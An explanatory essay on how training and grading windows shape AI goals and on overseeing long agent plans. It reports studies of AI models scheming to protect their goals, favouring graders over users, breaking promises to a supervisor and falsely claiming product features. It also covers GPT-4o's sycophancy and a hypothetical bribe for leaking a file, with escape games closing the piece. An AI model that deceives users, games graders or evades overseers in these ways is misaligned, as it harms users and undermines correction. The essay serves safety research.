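Ordinary gradient descent, which adjusts a network in small steps to reduce its present error, passed the test of whether training keeps an agent short-sighted. Population-based training often failed, even though the designers had changed only the training procedure and not the reward. This method trains several learners side by side. At regular intervals it replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%, then randomly varies settings such as the learning rate. Each learner is short-sighted, but the method compares them at the end of an interval, so learners that happened to invest in their own later rounds score better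 and get copied.

Krueger and colleagues found that Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action from experience, also sometimes failed, although it involves no such comparison. A likely reason is that learners tend to repeat their actions. Suppose a learner faces the original button, cannot see what it did last time, and repeats its last action 80% of the time. When it presses, it usually pressed the time before too, so its average reward is 1 − 8 = −7 for pressing and −2 for refraining. A learner with γ = 0 that compares these averages learns not to press. Its habit creates the same correlation between past and present actions that a reasoning agent might infer from being a copy.

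Their remedy, context swapping, rotates the learners through several copies of the environment, so that each learner leaves a copy before it can benefit from its own actions there. If there are more copies than steps between comparisons, no learner returns to a copy before the next comparison. With this change, both methods passed the tests.

In a more realistic simulation of news recommendation, recommenders can improve their accuracy by changing which users stay and what those users like. Population-based training made users' interests shift earlier, faster and further than ordinary training did, and context swapping did not fix this. Developers who compare several versions of a model over weeks of use and keep the best one may be adding the same kind of outer loop by hand.

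### Goals that extend past the episode

These incentives come from a flaw in the set-up, and a careful designer could in principle remove them. Carlsmith worries that a model may acquire a goal that extends beyond the episode even if nothing after the episode affects its training, and he describes two ways this could happen.

The first possibility is that the model's goal has no time limit, like the wish for gold coins in his earlier example. Later in training, the model understands its situation well enough to see that getting high reward now will protect its goal from being changed. From then on it performs well on purpose, so training does not correct the goal.

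On the second route, training itself produces the long-term goal. A model with the goal of gaining power next year has a reason to score as well as possible today, so a change that introduced such a goal could raise reward. In *Scheming AIs* (2023), Carlsmith estimated an overall probability of about 25% that a model would behave well in training as part of a bid for power, assuming that developers use standard methods to train goal-directed models capable of this strategy.

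The argument that training selects against such goals is based on how gradient descent works. Each update changes the network slightly, in the direction that most improves results on the current batch. If a goal leads the model to give up reward in that batch for a benefit in another episode, training should weaken the goal.

The second route is particularly hard to reach by small steps. Deceiving the trainers benefits a model only if it cares more about the time after training than about everything before it, and also knows that it is in training. Looking slightly further ahead brings none of this benefit and may distract the model from its present task, while a model that knows it is in training but has no long-term goal gains nothing from deception. Since each trait helps only when the other is already present, gradient descent puts little pressure on the model to develop either one for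 this purpose.

The order in which traits develop may help too. Language models learn from human text before anyone trains them to pursue goals, so they probably understand what their trainers want before they develop long-term goals of their own. Training could then attach the model's motivation to that understanding without having to build a separate goal.

These arguments are stronger against the second route than the first. Training can penalise a goal only if it changes what the model does during training, and the lack of a time limit may not change that behaviour. Designers could test for a goal with no time limit by offering the model rewards now that leave it worse off later, as the button does, and could train it to accept them. This stops working once a model recognises the test. The argument from small steps is also weaker if the model picks up long-term concerns from the human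 text it learned from, because gradient descent then doesn't have to build them.

Longer episodes make a model that cares only about reward within the episode harder to distinguish from one with unlimited ambitions. If episodes are long enough for an action to affect reward a month later, such a model has a reason to support any attempt to seize control of the reward process that would increase its reward within the month. But as Carlsmith notes, training that directly pressures a model to care about next month does not directly pressure it to care about the next trillion years.

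### Planning inside trained networks

Some networks plan ahead internally, without a separate search program. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) studied the part of Leela Chess Zero that proposes moves, which picks a move in a single pass with no search tree. The network keeps separate internal activity for each square of the board, so the researchers could replace the activity on one square with activity from a slightly different position and observe how the chosen move changed. Replacing the activity on the square where the player's next move after the current one would land had an unusually large effect. The researchers also found components that carried information from the squares of later moves to those of earlier ones. A simple probe (a small program trained to read information out of a network) could use the network's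 activity to predict the best move two turns ahead with 92% accuracy.

The 92% applies to positions in which Leela finds a single best line, so the network may not plan this way in every position. *Understanding the Learned Look-Ahead Behavior of Chess Neural Networks* (Cruz, 2025) reports signs that the same network can use information about positions up to seven moves ahead, and that its look-ahead depends heavily on the position.

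Language models plan over short stretches of text. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) reports that Claude 3.5 Haiku chose a rhyme in advance and built a line of poetry towards it. The researchers asked the model to continue a poem whose first line ended in "grab it". They found internal activity corresponding to "rabbit" before the model began the second line, and "rabbit" became the seventh and last word of that line. When they suppressed this activity, the model wrote a different line ending in "habit". When they inserted activity for "green", it wrote a line that led up to "green".

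Bush and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, report a similar result for an agent that plays the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban. The agent had no built-in simulator or search procedure. The researchers could predict the routes along which it would push the boxes from its internal activity, and they could change those routes by altering that activity.

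None of these plans reaches past the end of an episode. They show lookahead depth only over the distances the researchers tested, and they don't show a long goal horizon, because a model may be able to predict next year well without having any preference about it. To test for a long goal horizon, an experimenter has to change what the model believes will happen later, hold everything else fixed, and see whether its choice changes.

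There is some evidence of models thinking past the episode. Højmark and Newman (2026), in *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior*, noticed in ordinary test transcripts that GLM-5.3 occasionally considers how its present action might affect later training. For example, it reasons that a bad action could be reinforced, making similar actions more likely, and takes this into account when deciding what to do. The tests didn't mention training, and nobody had tried to provoke such reasoning.

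That looks like a goal horizon longer than an episode, at least some of the time, though a model's written reasoning doesn't always determine what it does. In the examples, GLM-5.3 appeared to be protecting goals that its developers would share. Højmark and Newman worry about the same reasoning in a model with goals its developers wouldn't share. Such a model could behave well in training so that training doesn't change those goals.

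### Models that track the grader

A model trained on many tasks might also learn to aim for high reward itself. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) calls a model reward-seeking to the extent that it represents its grader and adjusts its behaviour to what it believes the grader rewards. Such a model is hard to distinguish from a well-intentioned one, because the two act alike whenever the grader rewards what the developers want.

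The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, therefore changed the model's beliefs by training two copies of it on invented articles, papers and textbooks. In the first copy's documents, the grader prefers a certain style of code and the user or developer prefers the opposite. The second copy's documents reverse these preferences. If the first copy then uses the style more often than the second, the model is favoring the grader's preference, and the difference measures how strongly. The researchers didn't simply state the grader's preference in the prompt because capable models often suspect a test and choose the answer they think will look good.

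They applied the method to several stages of a capabilities-only training run for OpenAI's o3, without safety training. Over 14 coding tests, the model sided more with the grader against users and developers at later stages. In conflicts between two parties other than the grader, its preference changed comparatively little. More training had made the model more sensitive to graders in particular, rather than to authority in general.

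In another test, the model has to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool and then finds that it can't finish its task without that tool.

| Stage of training | Breaks the promise if it believes the grader rewards finishing | Breaks the promise if it believes the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late model is the more honest of the two when it believes honesty earns reward, so an overseer who tested only that case would conclude that training had improved it.

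As a check, the researchers used a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b that others had trained to cheat on tests. It shifted towards the grader's preference by an average of 86 points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), a second account of the work, adds that a weaker cheating model based on Kimi K2.5 shifted much less, and that models trained to flatter the user, the grader or OpenAI's leadership each favoured the party they were trained to flatter on short programming tasks.

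The trend may not hold for every model. The blog post *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, December 2026) tried the method on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after this kind of training, and did not find the effect. Reinforcement learning can evidently make a model more reward-seeking, but it doesn't always do so. The amount and variety of training are obvious possible explanations for the difference.

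The experiment also doesn't show how far ahead a reward-seeker's goals extend. Højmark and colleagues deliberately count as reward-seekers both models that want only a high grade on the current task and models that please the grader now to avoid being changed and to pursue some other aim later. *11 open empirical problems in reward seeking*, a list of research questions from Apollo Research, suggests that present models probably want the grade for its own sake. It regards models with a later aim as the stronger reason to fear resistance to correction, because safety training might teach them more about their graders without changing what they want.

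### Which motives training favours

*Physics of RL* offers a mathematical toy model in which training on varied tasks favours reward-seeking over simple habits that earn the same reward. This is because thinking about what the grader wants works in every kind of task, while a habit tends to work in only one.

As a rough calculation, suppose that a way of thinking becomes 1% more common relative to the alternatives each time training rewards it, and that reward-seeking starts out a thousand times rarer than any useful habit. After 1,000 rewarded steps on a single kind of task, the habit and reward-seeking have both grown about 21,000-fold, so reward-seeking is still a thousand times rarer. If the same steps are spread over 100 kinds of task, each with its own habit, then each habit is rewarded only ten times and grows by about 10%. Reward-seeking is rewarded on every task, so it still grows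 21,000-fold and ends up about 19 times as common as any one habit. In practice, it would catch up more slowly, because a rare way of thinking gets fewer chances to earn reward. In *Physics of RL*, too, enough variety can make up for a very rare start.

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), which Teun van der Weij and colleagues wrote with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, turns such arguments into a general framework. When a trait becomes more or less common during training, the framework separates the change into the training pressures that cause it, so that researchers can measure them. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of compute, more varied training favours strategies that work across environments, such as reward-seeking.

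Shortening the optimisation horizon does not remove this pressure. An agent trained with MONA on many kinds of task could still learn to seek approval for its own sake, in the form of the overseer's rating of the current step.

High reward is also compatible with several motives. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* describes three families of motives that all fit training as well as possible. "Fitness-seekers" want to be the model that training and deployment select, or want something closely tied to that, such as reward. Schemers want to be selected because the influence it gives them would help them achieve something else. The third family consists of mixtures of other motives that happen to produce the same behaviour. A schemer has a long goal horizon by definition, while a fitness-seeker may care only about the present episode.

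A model with a short goal horizon might still be open to distant influence. A February 2026 post, *Will reward-seekers respond to distant incentives?*, raises this question, and Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* considers it possible that outsiders could sway such models without breaking into the developer's systems. The second version of the button suggests how. Suppose an outsider plans to run many copies of a model in a situation that looks just like its normal work, and to give a reward of 10 to each copy that leaks a certain file. If leaking lowers the model's reward by 1 either way, a model that cares only about its present reward leaks the file once it is more than 10% sure that it is one of the outsider's copies.

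According to Redwood Research, many fitness-seekers would take little to satisfy, which makes them easy for other people or AIs to recruit. A developer could likewise try to keep such a model loyal by offering it more. But the offer works only if the model believes it, and a model that has seen many invented test scenarios has some reason to doubt what it reads about its rewards.

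## Grading before the consequences arrive

An agent can cause harm next month without caring about next month or even considering it. If the overseer's grade is final before the harm appears, training reinforces whatever behavior earned the grade. The programming agent in the earlier example therefore learns to skip backups at every discount factor if the evaluation window closes before the data is lost.

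Suppose customers ask a shopping chatbot whether a television has 8K resolution, but the listing doesn't include the resolution. The chatbot admits this 99% of the time and answers "yes" the other 1%. Customers rate the conversation as it ends, giving 3 for the honest answer and 5 for the "yes". If each round of training raises the odds of "yes" by 1% for every point of difference, the two answers are equally common after about 230 rounds, and "yes" makes up 99% of answers after about 460. The result is the same whether customers later lose $10 or $10,000, because the calculation doesn't include their loss. This can happen without the chatbot intending to deceive anyone. Shortening the optimisation horizon doesn't help, because the false answer gets the higher rating immediately.

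A short grading window also affects which harms remain after training. Customers give low ratings when they catch a false claim during the conversation, so training removes such claims but leaves those that customers discover only on delivery. The overseer then sees fewer problems and may conclude that the agent has improved. Similarly, a monitor that reads only part of a long record can miss harm spread across it.

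Chatbot developers rely heavily on quick ratings. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), raters compare responses, and training makes the model more likely to give the kind they prefer. *Position: We Need Large Language Models Optimized For Our Well-Being* (2026) argues that ratings from a single session favour agreement and validation. Developers use these ratings because they are cheap to collect, while later outcomes are rarely measured and hard to turn into frequent training signals.

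There is little direct evidence of how people's ratings change later. *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a browser extension that asks users to rate a chatbot conversation when it ends. The extension asks again when it detects a related event, such as a booking confirmation after a conversation about travel. Over two weeks, eight people gave 71 such pairs of ratings. Trust changed significantly (p = 0.045), mostly downwards, and participants said this was because they had checked the answers or reconsidered their options. With so few people and six qualities to rate, this is weak evidence of a general pattern.

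### Ratings before and after the outcome

In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested what happens when raters learn how a chatbot's advice turned out. They trained two small open models, Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B, to advise customers on products, restaurants or online courses. Each customer had one absolute requirement, such as 8K resolution, and could choose one of three options or none. The chatbot could see each option's price and eight features, some marked as unspecified. The customer had to ask about the features and sometimes about the price.

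The researchers scored each customer's true utility as follows:

- choosing nothing scores 0;
- choosing an option that fails the requirement scores −1;
- choosing an option that meets it scores the lowest price of any suitable option divided by the price paid.

If two televisions have 8K resolution and cost $1,438 and $1,860, buying the dearer one scores 0.77.

A larger model, Llama-3.1-70B, played the customers and compared the service at two stores. With immediate feedback, it based its judgment only on the conversations. With hindsight, it first made its choices and saw simulated outcomes, such as whether the television it bought really had 8K resolution. It got limited information about outcomes in "partial hindsight" and all of it in "oracle hindsight". Each task had 10,000 training comparisons.

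The table shows the shopping results for Llama-2-7B, with satisfaction rescaled from −1 to 1. PPO is a training algorithm in which the model generates new answers and a learned reward model scores them, while DPO trains the model directly on the recorded comparisons.

| Algorithm | Feedback | Satisfaction at the end of the conversation | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Immediate | 0.97 | −0.71 |
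| PPO | Partial hindsight | 0.41 | +0.18 |
| DPO | Immediate | 0.95 | −0.51 |
| DPO | Partial hindsight | 0.35 | +0.18 |

With immediate feedback, satisfaction rose throughout training while utility fell. A utility of −0.71 means that at least 71% of customers bought something that failed their one requirement. The chatbot had learned to claim features that the products lacked or that the listing did not mention. The gap was larger with PPO, perhaps because the model could keep searching for answers that the reward model scored highly. Llama-3-8B showed the same pattern with restaurants and courses. Hindsight made the chatbots more truthful, although a utility of 0.18 is far below the maximum of 1. In some cases, no option met the requirement, so even perfect advice could not have scored 1.

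Liang and colleagues attribute the difference to what the chatbot can influence. A rater who has to predict how a purchase will turn out relies on beliefs the chatbot has just helped form. The simulated outcome comes from a model that is not given the conversation, so persuasive claims cannot change it. They therefore argue that hindsight helps even if the simulator is inaccurate. When they used the small chatbot's own underlying model as the simulator, PPO training still gave a positive utility of 0.12. But a chatbot can exploit the simulator's errors even though it cannot cause them. If the simulator consistently overrated expensive televisions, for example, training would favour recommending them.

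### The human study

Liang and colleagues then recruited 200 people to use two versions of Llama-3-8B, one trained on immediate feedback and the other on partial hindsight. Each participant received a shopping requirement, asked the chatbot about the products and decided whether to buy. They rated the service from 1 to 5, learned whether any item they had bought met the requirement, and rated it again. Buyers then chose whether to keep or return the item, which gave the regret rate.

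| Measure | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| First rating | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | +0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The two chatbots' first ratings were nearly the same, so an overseer who stopped there would have had little reason to prefer the better one. For the chatbot trained on immediate feedback, the ratings also did not correlate significantly with how much individual customers gained.

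The participants were not spending their own money, and the outcome took seconds to reveal. The study therefore shows the effect of giving raters one missing fact, which leaves them an easier task than judging advice about a career or an illness. The use of simulated raters in training seems a smaller concern, because in a separate check of ten scenarios the model always preferred the same store as the majority of 30 people.

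Hindsight also reveals only part of what happened. In one example, a customer needs a dishwasher with adjustable racks. Options A and B both have them and cost $950 and $770, while the listing for option C omits this detail. The chatbot trained on partial hindsight says that only A qualifies. The customer buys it, finds that the racks adjust, and never learns that B would have saved $180. A chatbot that talks customers out of a good purchase could also avoid a low grade, because the customers never see what they missed.

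The length of the hindsight matters too. Suppose users discount the future by γ per step and each step's reward lies between 0 and 1. If raters see N steps of consequences, Liang and colleagues show that the comparison between two chatbots is wrong by at most

γᴺ⁺¹/(1 − γ)

At γ = 0.9 this limit is 3.1 for N = 10 and 0.05 for N = 50. At γ = 0.99, it is still 60 for N = 50. The guarantee is therefore weak when people care about a late harm almost as much as an early one. (Almost the same formula applied earlier to an overseer who delays its reactions to discourage manipulation.)

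### Later work on hindsight

The false claims were part of a broader change in the models. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) tested Liang and colleagues' RLHF models on further questions and found that RLHF had systematically made them more indifferent to the truth. Because it reused the same models, it is not an independent replication. Liang and colleagues had also run standard truthfulness tests on models trained only on the shopping task. On one set of questions about invented facts, accuracy was 57% before training, 50% after training on immediate feedback, and 58% after training on hindsight.

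*ReLiveGym* (2026) replays real events from past weeks, so nobody has to wait for outcomes or invent them. Agents make commitments each simulated day and later receive the settled results, for example in a memory that lists their past commitments and false alarms. A second method runs three agents side by side and accepts commitments only from the one that has done best so far. To save money, it drops agents on days 2 and 7. This could eliminate an agent whose approach only starts working in the third week, even though the test is designed to study long-running agents.

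### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Quick ratings also contributed to a failure outside the laboratory. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions late on 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day.

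The GPT-4o update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial, including changes to memory, fresher data and a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together these changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Users can favour agreeable answers when they give ratings, so the new reward probably made the problem worse. In *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), its first statement on the episode, OpenAI wrote that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time.

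The update generally did well on OpenAI's standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no test specifically for sycophancy before release. It decided to trust the positive results and later called this the wrong decision.

The trial with users was poorly suited to catching this problem because its measures included the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that had become a reward in training. If users give flattery a high rating when they receive it, a flattering model will score well in both training and the trial. A test can reveal the fault only if it measures something else, such as whether the advice was sound or whether users still valued it a month later.

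OpenAI promised to treat problems such as deception and unreliability as reasons to block a release, even when user trials look good. It also began adding sycophancy tests to its release process, planned an optional early testing phase, and said it would give more weight to expert testers. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* had already promised training changes to steer the model away from sycophancy. These measures mostly rely on experts and tests to anticipate harm, and none explicitly makes users' ratings depend on later results.

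The episode is weaker evidence about evaluation windows than the RLHS experiments are. OpenAI described its explanation as an early assessment and did not publish a comparison with the new reward removed. The fault also took only two days of widespread use to appear. Still, the episode shows that a company with several layers of testing can release a model that users rate highly but its own experts distrust.

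### Why managers inflate earnings that nobody believes

Company managers are the best-studied people who are graded early. Their wealth often depends on today's share price. Stein (1989), in *Efficient Capital Markets, Inefficient Firms*, showed that managers may inflate their results even when investors know they do so.

In his model, a manager can raise this year's earnings by b at a cost of c(b) next year, for example by cutting customer service. Investors see total earnings but not b. They treat higher earnings now as a sign of higher earnings later, and the manager sells a fraction π of their shares at the resulting price. Each extra dollar of earnings raises investors' forecast for every future year by α. If the return investors require is r, the manager keeps borrowing from next year until the cost of the last dollar is

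c′(b) = [(1 + r)/(1 − π)] · [1 + πα/r]

At r = 10%, a manager who sells no shares makes the efficient choice, giving up at most $1.10 next year for an extra dollar now. The same formula gives the other figures below.

| Share of holdings sold (π) | Weight on current earnings (α) | Given up next year for the last extra dollar now |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Any | $1.10 |
| 5% | 0.5 | $1.45 |
| 10% | 0.1 | $1.34 |
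| 10% | 0.5 | $1.83 |
| 20% | 0.5 | $2.75 |

Suppose a company would naturally earn 100 a year. Its manager sells 10% of their shares, α is 0.5, and the manager adds 6 to earnings each year at a cost of 8.8 the next. Reported earnings are then 100 + 6 − 8.8 = 97.2. Investors know about the practice, so they add back 2.8 and correctly conclude that natural earnings are 100. If the manager stops for a year, earnings fall to 91.2. Investors still add 2.8 and conclude that natural earnings are only 94, which lowers the company's value by 6 × 0.5/0.1 = 30. The manager therefore continues, even though the practice doesn't mislead investors and loses the company 2.8 a year.

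An overseer who knows that an agent's work looks better than it is can mark all the work down by the usual amount, but an agent that stops embellishing will then get less credit than it deserves. To remove the incentive to embellish, the overseer has to observe the embellishment itself or give less weight to the signs that the agent can manipulate. Stein's managers likewise have less reason to cut spending that investors can easily see, such as the cost of a new factory.

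### What managers do

Graham, Harvey and Rajgopal (2006), in *Value Destruction and Financial Reporting Decisions*, surveyed 401 senior financial executives. To meet an earnings target, 80% said they would cut discretionary spending such as research, advertising and maintenance, and 55.3% said they would delay a project even if that somewhat reduced the company's value. 78% said they would give up company value to make earnings smoother.

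The researchers also described a project with a 16% return at a company that needs only 12%. When taking the project meant exactly meeting analysts' forecasts, the probability of accepting it was 80%. When it meant missing them by ten cents a share, the probability fell to 59%. Only about a tenth of the executives contacted responded, and survey answers may differ from what people do, but the number who would admit to wasting money is still striking.

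In *Equity Vesting and Investment*, Edmans, Fang and Lewellen (2016) looked at actual spending. Chief executives often receive shares they cannot sell until the shares vest on a set date. Companies usually fix these dates years in advance, so the dates are unlikely to depend on current business conditions. When the amount of equity vesting in a quarter was one standard deviation higher, chief executives sold about $140,000 more in shares, 16% of the average. Annualised investment growth was lower by 0.2% of total assets, or 11% of the average ratio of investment to assets. Companies were also more likely to issue optimistic earnings guidance in those quarters, and chief executives tended to sell shares just afterwards.

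The cuts might have been efficient if the companies had been investing too much. Edmans and colleagues found no improvement in sales growth or operating costs, which counts against this explanation without ruling it out. They also got similar results using only shares granted at least two years earlier, so boards probably had not timed the vesting dates to match poor investment opportunities. A later paper, *The long term consequences of short term incentives* (2019), notes that long-run share returns could not show whether the cuts did harm, because many other decisions also affect those returns.

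### Deferred pay and clawbacks

Companies can lengthen a manager's evaluation window by deferring pay. According to Edmans and colleagues, a study by Flammer and Bansal found that shareholder proposals for more long-term pay improved companies' long-run performance. However, most of the shares in the vesting study had also been deferred, usually for three to five years. Deferral gives a manager reason to care about the share price at a later date, but as that date approaches, the manager again has a short-term reason to raise the price. Spreading out the vesting dates, or setting them after the manager leaves, should reduce this effect.

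A clawback lets a company recover pay it has already given out, usually when it has to correct its accounts. Chan, Chen and colleagues (2015), in *Substitution between Real and Accruals-Based Earnings Management*, compared 236 companies that had adopted clawbacks with 236 similar ones that had not. The adopters manipulated their accounts less but made more real changes to boost earnings, such as cutting research. Total manipulation, counting both kinds, rose slightly. The shift occurred mainly in fast-growing companies and those with many short-term investors. Adopters that made more of these real changes had higher profits and share returns at first, but the advantage disappeared after three years. Other researchers explain the cuts in research differently, for instance as a correction of overinvestment.

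These clawbacks penalised false accounts but not cutting a useful research project, which is legal and requires no later correction to the accounts. Similarly, if an overseer lowers an AI agent's reward only after finding a particular violation, the agent may learn to cause harm in ways the rule does not cover. A penalty for the delayed harm itself would cover more cases, but the overseer would have to detect the harm and trace it to the agent.

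Pay is also only part of a manager's motivation. In the survey by Graham and colleagues, more than three-quarters of executives cited their reputation and job prospects as a reason to meet earnings targets, and interviews suggested these mattered more than bonuses. An AI developer may create similar pressure by replacing models that score badly in early tests, even if it delays the rewards used in training.

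### Hindsight or foresight

Feedback based on outcomes made the shopping chatbot more honest, but in MONA's loan task it brought the hack back. The tasks differed in how reliable the outcome was. The chatbot could mislead customers about a television's resolution but could not change the resolution, and the simulated outcome correctly showed whether the purchase met the requirement. In the loan task, the recorded outcome was faulty.

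Waiting for outcomes before grading corrects for late harm only if the record of those outcomes is trustworthy. Otherwise, a longer window also rewards the agent for plans such as loosening the tests. Simulation avoids the wait and spares real users the harm, but the agent can learn behavior that the simulator overrates. An overseer who grades by foresight gives the agent no credit for making later results look good, but is limited by what they can predict.

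| Can the agent make a bad outcome look good? | Can the overseer predict the outcome reliably? | Suitable remedy | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | Wait for the outcome or simulate it | Advice about products whose features someone can check |
| Yes | Yes | Foresight | An agent that writes the tests for its own code |
| No | Yes | Foresight, with outcomes as a check | A skipped backup |
| Yes | No | Neither alone; restrict the agent or measure the outcome independently | An agent that runs a long project and reports on its success |

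Waiting is unsuitable in all four cases if the harm is irreversible, because the first bad outcome may be the one that most needed preventing. Waiting also slows training. A developer who needs three months to learn each outcome gets only four rounds of feedback a year, and users may have switched to another model by the time the feedback arrives.

An overseer who waits for a late outcome may still not know what caused it. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) discusses a four-week trial of chatbot use by Fang and colleagues, which assigned people to different types of conversation and ways of interacting. These assignments had no significant effect on the measured outcomes. People who chose to use the chatbot more had worse outcomes, but their difficulties may have led to heavy use rather than resulted from it. Training on that association could penalise a chatbot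 for helping people who were already struggling.

An overseer can also use late outcomes to correct its own predictions without basing the agent's reward on them directly. If customers return televisions they were expected to like, the overseer can investigate and start marking down claims that the listing doesn't support. This keeps a person's judgement between the recorded outcome and the reward. If the overseer instead adjusts its approval automatically to match the record, training will again favour whatever makes the record look good, only more slowly.

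## People approving plans longer than they can follow

Once an agent is in use, a person oversees it mostly by approving, changing or stopping what it proposes. In training, later grades can correct a mistaken grade, but an approved action takes effect at once.

### How much work one approval covers

On 20 November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues at METR reported that public models now succeed about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person up to 27 hours. The tasks are mostly software work with checkable answers. The task length is doubling about every 3.6 months. If that continued for another year, it would reach about 270 hours, nearly seven working weeks.

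These figures measure human working time, not lookahead, so they mainly show an overseer how much work can follow from a single approval. An agent may finish a 27-hour task by reacting to each problem as it appears. In that case, whoever approves the task at the start is approving steps that nobody, including the agent, has worked out yet. Even when there is a plan, the agent may depart from it. Chen and colleagues describe agents that, on long tasks, lose track of earlier decisions, drift from the goal or declare a half-finished job done.

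The growth rate of time horizons is more certain than their length in hours. METR treats the average time of successful human attempts as a task's exact length. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in those times and found that the doubling time moved by less than 10% in every variation. But a systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, which would put the true value of the new figure anywhere from 12 to 62 hours.

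Progress is also slower on work that requires judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff found none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Reinforcement learning is harder to apply when success takes a long time to confirm, so agents may be weakest on plans whose results arrive late.

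A 50% success rate can combine tasks an agent always completes with tasks it always fails. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, METR found that a GPT-5 agent always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. A person who could tell these groups apart would know which plans to approve. Some work is worth delegating only if the agent succeeds at least 98% of the time, and METR estimates that measuring a 99% horizon would take about 300 highly varied tasks in each range of lengths. Nobody has yet measured a task length below which an overseer can safely stop checking.

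### One path out of many

A person who approves an agent's next action usually sees only that action. *From Control to Foresight* (He and Lim, 2026) points out that the agent may have explored a tree of possible actions and their effects, while the person sees only the path it proposes. With four options at each of ten steps, the tree has more than a million paths. The person can refuse the proposal but has little basis for preferring an alternative.

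He and Lim propose that the agent should simulate several futures and show them to the person before either commits to anything. In their example, an agent planning a trip suggests a cheap flight with a one-hour layover. A user who sees only this offer might well accept it. The simulation shows that the short connection has a 30% risk of delay, that a later flight avoids the risk for $50 more, and that another route uses a different airport. The user can now work out that the later flight is worth the extra $50 if a delay would cost them more than about $167.

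The designer has to choose how far ahead to simulate, how many futures to show and how much detail to include. Looking further ahead reveals more consequences, but the errors compound and the person has more to take in. Simulation is most reliable when the rules are known, as in games or running code. In open-ended tasks, a language model's predictions about the results of its own plan may be incomplete or too optimistic.

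He and Lim's paper is a perspective piece with no experiment, so it is an open question whether people would decide better with such previews. If the agent chooses which futures to show and is trained to win approval, it could also learn to leave out those that make its proposal look bad. A separate simulator, like the one used to train the shopping chatbot, would make such omissions harder.

The agent may not have explored any alternatives. *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight* (Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models that handle both text and images on tasks including crossing a frozen lake, moving objects with a robot arm and solving Sokoban puzzles. The models could try out actions in a simulator before taking them, but some did so in fewer than 1% of cases. Models misused the simulator's predictions in about 15% of cases, and performance sometimes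 fell by up to 5% when simulation was available or compulsory.

In these action tasks, most models did worse on average with access to the simulator, though the GPT-5 family was an exception. Larger GPT models used it less often than smaller ones, and Llama models used it most but gained little. The simulator was a copy of the real environment, so inaccurate predictions cannot explain the poor results. Qian and colleagues attribute them mainly to the models' difficulty in deciding when to simulate, interpreting the outcome and using it in later decisions. The models all date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may use simulation better. Still, He and Lim's remedy may often require the agent to produce a preview specially for the person, because there is no hidden tree to reveal. People could misread that preview in the same ways that the models misread the simulator's output.

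### Judges who rely on stronger advisers

An overseer who can't follow a plan can ask someone who can, but then has to decide whether to trust the answer. Users of the forum LessWrong tried this in 2023 in a series of games called *Deception Chess*. A player faced a stronger opponent and could consult three advisers who were stronger still. One adviser was honest and the other two tried to deceive the player, who didn't know which was which because someone else had assigned the roles at random and told the advisers in private. The opponent in the first game was Komodo 12, a computer player on Chess.com. A second game, with a different player and advisers, used Komodo 10, which Chess.com rates at 1400.

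The series has one game per line-up, which is too few to show how often a player in this situation would win. The situation is hard under the rules because the two deceptive advisers can agree with each other, so the player can't rely on the majority. The player has to test the advisers' claims, but can do so only within their own lookahead depth. They can check on the board whether a move loses a knight two moves later, but probably not whether it leaves the king weak fifteen moves later. A deceptive adviser can therefore recommend good moves for most of the game and save the bad one for a position where the damage takes a long time to appear.

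Chess players have some protection, because an adviser whose suggested move loses a piece also loses credibility for the rest of the game. Someone approving a single plan has no record of the adviser's earlier suggestions to learn from. One commenter on the games suggested using poker or backgammon instead, because deception would be easier in them and they might be closer to real decisions.

In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) had language models play enough games against each other to estimate success rates. In each game, a "Guard" tries to keep control and a "Houdini" tries to defeat the Guard. The researchers gave every model an Elo rating in each role and compared these ratings with its general ability, measured by its rating on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking of chatbots.

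There were four games:

- In *Mafia*, five villagers try to identify one secret killer through discussion and votes.
- In *Debate*, a judge reads an argument between two models and decides which side is correct.
- In *Backdoor Code*, the Houdini hides a fault in a program. The program must still pass its original tests and give a wrong answer on an input the Houdini chooses, and the Guard must not find the program suspicious.
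- In *Wargames*, a model plays an AI trying to escape from a company over five simulated months, while another plays the company's monitor and a third decides what happens.

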